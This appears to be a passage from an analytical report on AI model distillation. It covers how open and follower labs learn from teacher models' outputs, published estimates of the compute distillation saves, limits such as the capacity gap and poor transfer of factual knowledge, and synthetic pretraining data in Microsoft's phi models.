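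Followers don't have to run a teacher themselves, because others publish its answers. Olmo 3's developers took many of QwQ-32B's finished traces from a public dataset and ran the model only to complete unfinished traces or add new ones. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) follows the ancestry of 83 popular post-training datasets, and one standard step it records is keeping an existing question and having a stronger model write a long solution. Once one group has generated the solutions, others can train any number of students on them.

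American companies now rely heavily on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites an estimate that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

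Sequoia, a venture capital firm, describes how American companies can indirectly gain capabilities from closed American models. Chinese companies allegedly extract those capabilities and release open models, and American companies then lawfully train on the open models' answers. A company like Thinking Machines is allowed to train on answers from Kimi, a Chinese open model, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid the same use of their models' answers.

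CNAS similarly argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, the others can freely distill from that developer's models. CNAS offers this as a reason to stop the first extraction, but that would be hard, because blocking five of the six companies that the US security agencies accuse would achieve little if the sixth released a strong open model.

But the agencies say all six companies queried American models, which they would have had little reason to do if open models were perfect substitutes. The companies apparently expect to learn something from a current leader's model that they can't learn from each other's. However, they are competing close to the frontier, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about a developer content to be a year behind.

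### If a closed model taught the open teacher

The main objection to this position is that the open teachers may depend on closed ones. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on any of the answers that Anthropic accuses it of taking from Claude, then Inkling learned from Claude secondhand and Inkling-Small thirdhand. If the leading labs cut off the first student, every later teacher could be weaker or take longer to arrive.

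The objection matters mainly for levels that only closed models have reached so far, because nobody can recall the copies of open models, such as Kimi K2.5, that have reached earlier levels. Nobody has measured how much losing access to the leaders would delay new open models. Suppose an open model normally matches a new frontier level after six months. If the loss added three months, a follower aiming to be 12 months behind would still find a teacher in month nine. If it added eight, the open teacher would arrive in month 14, too late to help.

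The delay might also grow. If losing access set open developers back by a fixed three months, their lag would increase once and then stay the same. But if each open model learned from a weaker predecessor, open models could improve more slowly. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If open models improved by only 12 points a year, they would fall nearly two months further behind each year.

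The supply of new teachers also depends on developers continuing to give their models away. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they have announced no final policy. If they did restrict access, American products built on existing Chinese models would keep working but gradually fall behind.

Sequoia suggests that frontier companies sell approved American and allied firms the right to train on somewhat older capabilities. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison quotes, would go further and ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for US companies. Both proposals imply that today's open teachers are worse than the leaders' models, or arrive later than American developers would like.

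### The search for an open teacher with no closed ancestor

An open model that trailed the frontier by the usual lag, with no closed model among its teachers or its teachers' teachers, would largely answer the objection. R1-Zero comes closest, since it had no teacher during reinforcement learning, but its base model was trained on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. The Allen Institute also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning alone, but their base model had already been trained on the traces from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

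A model trained on today's web may never meet the strictest standard of independence from closed models. *Model Maps* (2026), which traces the ancestry of models and their data, finds many OpenAI sources far back in the training data it examines. It also recounts that Anthropic noticed Claude 4 repeating falsehoods that originated in Claude 3's outputs, which Anthropic had accidentally collected from the web. A more realistic test would exclude only the deliberate use of closed models.

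Olmo 3 would be a good place to try this, because anyone can remove the text written by closed models from its published data and retrain it. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole 56-day training run cost $2.75 million. By the same accounting, repeating everything after the main pretraining stage would cost about $570,000, plus replacement data. Olmo 3 is fairly small, so the result might not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3.

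For larger models, developers disclose too little to reconstruct the chain of teacher models. Even Olmo 3's complete records lead back to R1 and Qwen models whose training data is private. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) states only that some of the data was "synthetically generated or augmented". The card does not name Inkling as a teacher, although the company's announcement on the same day does. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that even for public datasets, information about where the data came from is scattered across papers, blogs and download pages.

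Researchers can look for traces of a teacher in a model's writing. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) examined released models with no reported teacher and found four that resembled a single model family about as closely as known students resemble their teachers. Five others, including xAI's Grok-4.7, most resembled OpenAI's GPT models. But *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that possible teachers may have learned from one another. A model that writes like GPT could have learned directly from GPT's answers, from an open model trained on them, or from copies of them on the web.

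## How much training a teacher saves

The teacher saving is the factor by which access to a teacher cuts the training compute or money needed to reach a given capability. Published figures range from a few-fold to more than 2,000-fold. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the figures count. Some cover only one stage of training, and most leave out the cost of the teacher.

### What probabilities teach that answers don't

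Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They noticed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers are informative. A model that correctly recognises a picture of a BMW still gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", whereas the picture's label contains only "BMW".

A language model does something similar when it chooses among possible next tokens. It computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each token and turns the scores into probabilities:

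pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model's vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Target in ordinary training | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 6 | 100% | 95.0% | 66.5% |
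| Sydney | 3 | 0% | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| purple | 0 | 0% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

Ordinary training treats "Sydney" and "purple" as equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities show that "Sydney" is a sensible mistake, so the student also learns what sort of word belongs there. At a temperature of 1, both wrong answers have such low probabilities that the difference between them hardly affects training. At a temperature of 3, if an untrained student gives each token a probability of one third, training on the softened probabilities pushes "purple" down almost three times as hard as "Sydney".

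The full loss combines the teacher's probabilities with the correct answer:

L = λ × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (−ln q(correct token))

In the first part, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, both at temperature T. The second part is the ordinary pretraining loss, at a temperature of 1. Softening the probabilities weakens their effect on training, and the factor T² makes up for this. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the first part counted for much more than the second.

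"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, the student's training images included no 3s. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction for its bias against answering "3". It had learned to recognise them from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

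### Learning from text, or from the student's own attempts

Output distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The loss for each token is −ln q(token), as in pretraining, and the student gets only the token the teacher sampled. If the teacher completed the sentence about Australia a thousand times, it would write "Canberra" about 950 times and "Sydney" about 47 times. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but the student needs many more examples to learn it.

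A student that trains only on a teacher's text doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. When it makes one, it has to continue from a text unlike those it has seen, and further errors can follow. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to combine V4's specialists, addresses this because the student learns from its own text. Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities for each next token are from the teacher's:

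D = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The student is penalized most for tokens that it picks often but the teacher would almost never pick. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why training on the teacher's probabilities can be more efficient than reinforcement learning, which typically gives one reward for a whole attempt. The teacher's probabilities provide a correction for every token, so a solution of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 corrections.

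| Method | Who writes the text | What the teacher supplies | Possible with only a public interface? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output distillation | Teacher | Text | Yes |
| Probability distillation | Usually people or the teacher | Probabilities for every possible next token | No, if the interface returns only text |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities at each point in the student's text | No, if the interface returns only text |

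An outsider can partly imitate on-policy distillation by asking a closed model to grade the student's finished answers, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. But this gives only one grade for the whole answer. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists some proposed "black-box" versions, which are meant to work without access to the teacher's internals.

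### Why imitation disappointed researchers in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, many developers tried to copy it cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style and became better at following instructions, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the models had trouble noticing these shortcomings. The paper concluded that a company with a powerful base model could keep its advantage.

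Imitation has become more useful because the open base models that followers start from are much stronger and teachers now write reasoning traces. Besides the answer to a problem, a trace shows the student how to try an approach, check it and backtrack. Coding and problem solving are now among the skills that students gain most from imitation. A 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek's R1 scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 9.3%.

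### The same model with and without a teacher

The most direct measurement comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. That copy trained for more than 10,000 steps with 512 attempts per step, or over five million attempts in total. DeepSeek fine-tuned another copy, without reinforcement learning, on two or three passes through 800,000 examples generated with R1.

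| Test (% correct) | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek did not publish the GPU hours for either copy, so these figures are rough estimates. The reinforcement learning resembled R1-Zero's in its number of steps, attempts per step and active parameters, and R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours. The 32-billion-parameter model had a lower limit on the length of its answers, so this estimate assumes it took half as many, or about 50,000. For distillation, DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU hours creating the fine-tuning data, and three passes through about four billion tokens would take perhaps 2,000 to 4,000 more. On those assumptions, distillation used about a sixth of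 the compute and produced a much better model. Neither figure includes the compute used to train R1.

This was a single run with the methods of early 2025, so better reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. But DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning to the distilled copy would substantially raise its scores too.

Small models seem to need a teacher more. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics did better and reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. R1's student of the same size, built on a newer version of that Qwen model, reached 55.5%.

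### What a thousand examples can do

A very small amount of teacher text can change how a model works. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early Google reasoning model, write a reasoning trace and answer for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then selected 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

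Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU hour. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME 2024 problems the model solved from eight to 15 out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues then blocked some of its attempts to stop reasoning and inserted the word "Wait", which led it to check its work. With this change, it solved 17 problems, one fewer than its teacher.

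Even without the "Wait" trick, the s1 model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning copy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. Its final training run took seven GPU hours, compared with tens of thousands for DeepSeek's. But the s1 team started from a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already post-trained, while DeepSeek started from one that had only been pretrained. The seven hours also exclude the compute Google used to train Gemini and to generate the traces with it.

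A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and the s1 team found that only 53.6% of their answers were correct. Training on all 59,000 examples didn't improve the model substantially further. The examples probably taught the model to reason at length with what it had already learned in pretraining. If so, a teacher can bring out an ability cheaply only if someone has already paid to train the student on the underlying knowledge.

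More examples from a better teacher can still help. Muennighoff and colleagues list another 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 17,000 examples from R1, that scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for DeepSeek's own student, trained on 800,000. Most of the gain therefore came from a small part of the data. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the s1 team later got a better model by replacing Gemini's traces with those of R1, an open-weight teacher.

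### A tenfold saving on the last stage

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on text from a teacher model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
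| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation used a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning and also scored higher on the report's five other tests. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not increase the number it could solve at least once. Alibaba took this as a sign that a stronger teacher adds something a student can't easily find alone. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between 90.0% and 93.3% is one problem.

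The tenfold saving applies only to this last stage. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* that pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 1.26 million GPU hours. On-policy distillation saved about 16,000 GPU hours, a little over 1% of the pretraining total.

A larger estimate of the compute saving, 50- to 100-fold, comes from a 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab. The lab found that on-policy distillation needed seven to ten times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning, and converted this into compute by allowing for shorter texts and smaller batches. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which sets out to test the claim, points out that the post did not report separate GPU hours for the two methods. Alibaba's tenfold figure is therefore more trustworthy.

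### Does an outsider lose much by having only text?

Several papers published in 2026 found that on-policy distillation clearly beat fine-tuning on a teacher's text. If that is right, closed models would be much more useful as teachers to their owners than to anyone else. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) suspected that the papers' comparisons were unfair to fine-tuning. They re-ran four published comparisons, choosing the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) separately for each method and keeping only correct teacher answers.

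Most of on-policy distillation's advantage over fine-tuning disappeared in the re-run, where it led by 0.1 to 2.8 points across the four comparisons. In one of them, the published scores were 63.1 for on-policy distillation and 28.8 for fine-tuning, while the re-run scores were 78.0 and 75.2.

Xie and colleagues also ran their own experiments on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of each model into specialists, then taught the specialists' skills back to the original. Fine-tuning, probability distillation and on-policy distillation all recovered nearly all of the specialists' gains. With the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours as fine-tuning, mostly because the student model had to keep generating new answers. These figures exclude the one-time computation needed to generate the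 teachers' text.

In these tests, a developer who has only the teacher's text loses little accuracy and spends less on training, provided it can filter out wrong answers. But the specialists had the same starting point as their students, which probably made them easy to imitate. A follower learning from Claude has a teacher that is much larger and much less like its student.

### When the teacher's own cost counts

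Whether distillation saves compute overall depends on who needs the teacher and for what. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this for Apple by training students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They used probability distillation in place of ordinary pretraining. Slightly simplified, their formula for the total cost is:

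C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The formula adds the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's training text, and train the teacher.

If a student with 8 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, its training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Running a teacher with 70 billion parameters on those tokens takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly three times as much. Training that teacher on 1.4 trillion tokens takes another 5.9 × 10²³. The total is 16 times the compute needed to train the student alone.

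Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer that must train a teacher for only one student always gets a better student by spending the same compute on ordinary training. Distillation can be more efficient if the teacher already exists or its owner has other uses for it. Even then, ordinary training catches up after a certain amount of student training, which is larger for larger students.

A follower that pays a few dollars per million tokens for a leader's answers benefits most, because the leader has already trained the teacher and also sells it to other customers. A leader that distills its own flagship model into several cheaper ones benefits for similar reasons.

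These results apply less directly to reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well small models predicted English web text, where the alternative to a teacher is more training on the same kind of text. For reasoning, the alternative is often reinforcement learning. A teacher's solutions could save far more training in that case, because a weak model seldom solves hard problems by itself.

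A teacher doesn't have to be stronger than its student to help in pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) trained teachers and students of several sizes on 50 billion tokens each. Students with teachers their own size improved on every measure. Smaller teachers raised scores on practical tests, but made the largest student worse at predicting the kind of text it had trained on. Some of the benefit therefore comes from learning from probabilities instead of single tokens, whether or not the teacher knows more.

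### The 2,000-fold claim

Wani and colleagues at Lenovo report the largest saving. They estimate that distilling a version of R1 into the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and that pretraining Qwen3 itself took 1.7 × 10²⁴. They conclude that creating the distilled model is over 2,000 times more efficient than training the ordinary one.

But the distilled model is the ordinary one with extra training, so a developer starting from scratch would need enough compute for both, which is 0.05% more than for the ordinary model alone. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can add a lot of reasoning ability to a finished model with very little extra compute. Similarly, distillation from R1 added about 0.1% to the training compute of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and raised its AIME 2024 score from 10% to 50.4%.

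The 8.5 × 10²⁰ figure is unreliable, though two errors in it roughly cancel. Wani and colleagues assume 750 tokens per example, which is very short for reasoning traces. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of competition problems. That assumption makes the estimate too low, but they also push it up by counting all 685 billion of the teacher's parameters, when only about 37 billion are active for each token.

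### Epoch AI's estimate of several-fold

Epoch AI finds weak evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed for a given score several-fold across a broad range of tests. The reduction can be much larger for narrow skills. Models distilled from R1 matched ordinary models on GPQA with several times less pretraining compute, and on MATH with orders of magnitude less.

R1's students show why the choice of test matters so much.

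| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

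The 7-billion-parameter student scores within five points of its teacher, R1, on MATH-500, but 22 to 28 points below it on the other three tests. A developer who looked only at MATH-500 would wrongly think the student had matched R1 for a tiny fraction of the cost.

For broader abilities, Epoch AI relies on two rough comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The first comparison is in tokens and the second in parameters, and neither converts directly into compute.

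Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. It expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning too, and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched the teacher's broad set of abilities.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't make a better student

A student may be too weak to follow a very good teacher. Busbridge and colleagues describe this capacity gap with a formula for the student's loss, its average prediction error:

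L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could achieve alone, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to match. A better teacher also has a lower L_T, which helps the student, but past some point the increase in g outweighs this benefit and further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse.

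*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found a similar problem with reasoning traces. Across many pairs of teachers and students, a teacher's size or reasoning score did not reliably predict how much its students improved. QwQ-32B was often a better teacher than models with 235 or 671 billion parameters, and R1's traces often did not work well for a 3-billion-parameter student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests checking a trace beforehand by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it.

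*ForkLeft* (2026) found an exception to this pattern when it distilled ordinary language models into diffusion models, which can fill in text out of order. Each stronger teacher produced a larger gain, and the trend had not levelled off with the strongest one. For the larger student, the average gain rose from 1.5 to 3.2 points. But the teachers had at most 30 billion parameters, so the experiment didn't test the very large gaps between teacher and student at which R1's traces failed.

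The capacity gap makes the current leader less important as a teacher for a follower training a small, cheap model. A medium-sized open model may work just as well or better. The gap is less of a concern for a follower training something as large as Kimi K3.

### Skills that transfer poorly

Distillation can improve one skill at the expense of others. In *ReAD* (2026), Cheng, Zhou and colleagues distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one. In each run they used the whole token budget on one of eight skills, such as mathematics or tool use, and then tested all eight. The skills that improved most gained more from 20 to 80 million tokens than from 80 to 150 million. The average harm to the other skills grew with the budget.

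When Xie and colleagues taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student with 8-billion-parameter teachers, fine-tuning on the teachers' text recovered 99.3% of the teachers' gains on tasks such as web shopping, but lowered the student's scores on unrelated tests by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3% of the gains but lowered the unrelated scores by only 3.3 points. Followers that query a closed model can only fine-tune on its text, though they can mix in other training data to protect the skills they want to keep.

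Facts are especially hard to transfer. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) varied how much weight the student's training gave to the teacher's probabilities. More weight generally improved reasoning. In pretraining, a moderate amount also improved factual recall, but in mid-training, after the student had learned a great deal, the weights that improved reasoning tended to reduce recall. This fits Inkling-Small's low recall score and the 2023 finding that imitation did little to improve factual accuracy. A small model may have too little capacity to store all the facts its teacher can recall.

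### Whether the gains reflect general ability

Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. That warning applies to most of these experiments, because they measure success with mathematics, science and programming tests, and the training examples often come from the same subjects.

The 2025 AIME is a partial check, because it took place after DeepSeek released R1's students. In NetEase Youdao's results, the gap between R1 and its 14-billion-parameter student grew from about 10 points on the 2024 competition to 27 on the 2025 one. The 2024 score therefore greatly overstated how close the student was to its teacher on new problems. The student may have learned patterns that suited the older questions, or the 2025 problems may have been harder in ways that a smaller model handles badly.

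## Whether useful synthetic data needs a stronger model to write it

Most experiments with teachers concern post-training, which usually takes a small share of a model's training compute. But developers also use models to write text for pretraining, where much larger savings are possible. Followers depend on the leaders for those savings too if only a frontier model can write useful pretraining text, but not if a small, free model can do it.

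A model can improve a training set by writing new text from scratch, rewriting text that people wrote, or selecting the best existing text. It can also attempt problems many times, and the developer can keep the solutions that pass a check. Microsoft's phi models, the best-known attempt to replace a lot of web text with a smaller amount of good text, have used all four methods.

### From phi-1 to phi-4

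In *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-3.5 to write roughly a billion tokens of Python textbooks and exercises. A model gives similar answers when it gets the same request repeatedly, so they varied the topics and intended readers. They added about six billion tokens of code from the web, selected by a filter trained on GPT-4's ratings. The resulting model, phi-1, had only 1.3 billion parameters but solved 50.6% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test.

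Its successor was the same size and covered common-sense reasoning as well as code. According to a summary of *Textbooks Are All You Need II (phi-1.5)*, the model trained on 30 billion tokens and matched or beat much larger open models on reasoning tasks.

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a far bigger effort. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Microsoft created 50 types of synthetic data for it, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Each type began with "seeds", such as passages from web pages or books, pieces of code or real questions. A series of prompts then turned each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a worked solution, which a model criticised and revised. Much of the variety therefore came from the human-written seeds.

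| Source of phi-4's pretraining text | Share of training | Different tokens | Passes through the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Microsoft repeated the synthetic text so often because this worked better in its trials than adding fresh web pages.

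*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training took 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips. That is about 970,000 GPU hours, or $1.9 million at $2 an hour. If GPT-4o had written all 400 billion synthetic tokens at OpenAI's list price of $10 per million, they would have cost $4 million, about twice as much as the training run. Microsoft may have paid less per token, but it also had to generate drafts that it later revised or threw away. Generating data with a strong model can evidently be a large part of a small model's cost.

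### How phi-4 beat its teacher

Abdin and colleagues name GPT-4o as phi-4's teacher. Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o in science and competition mathematics, but worse on most other tests.

| Test | phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.2 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 44.6 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 77.9 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
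| HumanEval (programming) | 67.8 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.9 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 7.6 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

A student can beat its teacher if it trains on answers that are better than the teacher's usual ones. Microsoft collected tens of millions of problems written by people, many of which had no accurate solution. It had a model answer each of these several times and kept the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and its wrong attempts all give the same answer, the majority of nine attempts will be right 73% of the time. If the wrong attempts differ, the most common answer is right even more often. When choosing seed questions, Microsoft also dropped those on which every attempt agreed, because they were too easy, and those on which the answers were entirely inconsistent.

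For programming, Microsoft could check the code by running it. It also took code that people had written and asked a model to describe the task the code performs. It kept the description only if a model could closely reproduce the original code from it. The model only had to write the question, because a person had already written the answer.

In phi-4's post-training, Microsoft looked for single tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds. A program stopped a solution at various points, had the model finish it many times from each point, and counted how often the final answer was correct. If one token sharply changed that rate, Microsoft trained phi-4 to prefer the alternative that made success more likely. This method requires known answers and many attempts, but it doesn't require a teacher model that is better at math than phi-4.

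Abdin and colleagues conclude that their methods go beyond distillation. The results in mathematics and science support this, but they don't show that Microsoft could have built phi-4 without GPT-4o. In the last stage of post-training, GPT-4o wrote some of the answers and judged about 850,000 pairs of them. Microsoft did not publish a version of phi-4 trained on data from a weaker model.

### Contamination and missing facts

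The phi models' high scores led to suspicion that test questions had leaked into their training data. In a 2023 spoof, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*, Rylan Schaeffer reported perfect scores from a tiny model trained only on benchmark questions. Synthetic text makes leaks harder to find, because a teacher model that has seen a test can write variations of the questions that share few phrases with the originals.

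Abdin and colleagues say they improved how they removed test questions from phi-4's training data. Their best evidence is phi-4's performance on the November 2024 AMC competitions for American high-school students, which took place after they had collected all the training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger frontier models. Leaked questions therefore can't explain its strength in competition mathematics, but they could still have raised its other scores or those of the earlier phi models.

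A more serious objection is that models trained on synthetic text lack factual knowledge. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. When rewritten web pages made up half the training text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points and the gain on MATH grew to 8.1. Microsoft therefore kept some ordinary web pages in phi-4's training. Phi-4 still did worse than phi-3 on SimpleQA, though part of that drop may come from training it to admit when it doesn't know.

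In March 2026 Microsoft released a successor that also reads images, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Microsoft trained it mainly on open-source data and used GPT-4o and o4-mini to replace inaccurate image captions. By then GPT-4o was almost two years old and o4-mini almost one, so neither was close to the frontier. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft trained the model on about 200 billion tokens of text and images, a fifth of what its competitors used. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* attributes the largest improvements to filtering, correcting errors and adding synthetic data.

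### Textbooks by weaker writers

When a model writes a textbook from a short prompt, the facts and explanations come from its own memory. Its mistakes and gaps pass to the model trained on the textbook, so a more knowledgeable writer should produce a better one. Experiments with weaker writers fit this expectation, but none tests it directly.

Hugging Face imitated Microsoft's approach by having an open model, Mixtral 8x7B, write Cosmopedia, a dataset of 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. In *BeyondWeb*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) compared Cosmopedia with a much simpler method, summarizing existing web pages. They trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of good web text plus 10 billion tokens of synthetic text. The average score on 14 tests was 47.1% with Cosmopedia, 46.7% with summaries of the same web pages by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model,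 and 45.5% with the web text repeated instead. Summarizing therefore produced three-quarters of Cosmopedia's gain over repeating the web text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write textbooks. Models trained only on these textbooks predicted human text clearly worse than models trained on unfiltered web pages. A mixture of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web pages did better than web pages alone, but only once training exceeded about 20 billion tokens.

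### How large a rewriter needs to be

A model that rewrites a page has the facts in front of it, so it can turn a rambling blog post into a clear article, a table or a set of questions and answers without knowing much about the subject. A 2024 method called WRAP made pretraining more than three times faster this way. Nvidia then used more varied prompts to rewrite about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset.

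Kang and colleagues found a larger effect in a study of more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters each. With the larger amounts of training data, models trained on text that was one-third rewritten pages reached a given prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. The same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had produced the disappointing textbooks rewrote the pages.

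*BeyondWeb* reports that an 8-billion-parameter student needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a web dataset with little filtering. Part of this 7.7-fold gain comes from the source pages, which the researchers selected carefully from a better collection before rewriting them. The gain over the best part of Nvidia's synthetic data was 2.7-fold. The researchers work for DatologyAI, which sells data preparation.

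Three groups have varied the size of the rewriter while keeping the prompt and source pages the same. The table gives average test scores from two of these groups, for students trained on about 20 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The rows use different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Student | 270 million (writer's parameters) | 1 billion | 3–4 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
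| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *BeyondWeb*, 1 billion parameters | – | 47.3 | 48.8 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 1.2 billion | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.1 | – | 14.7 | 14.8 |
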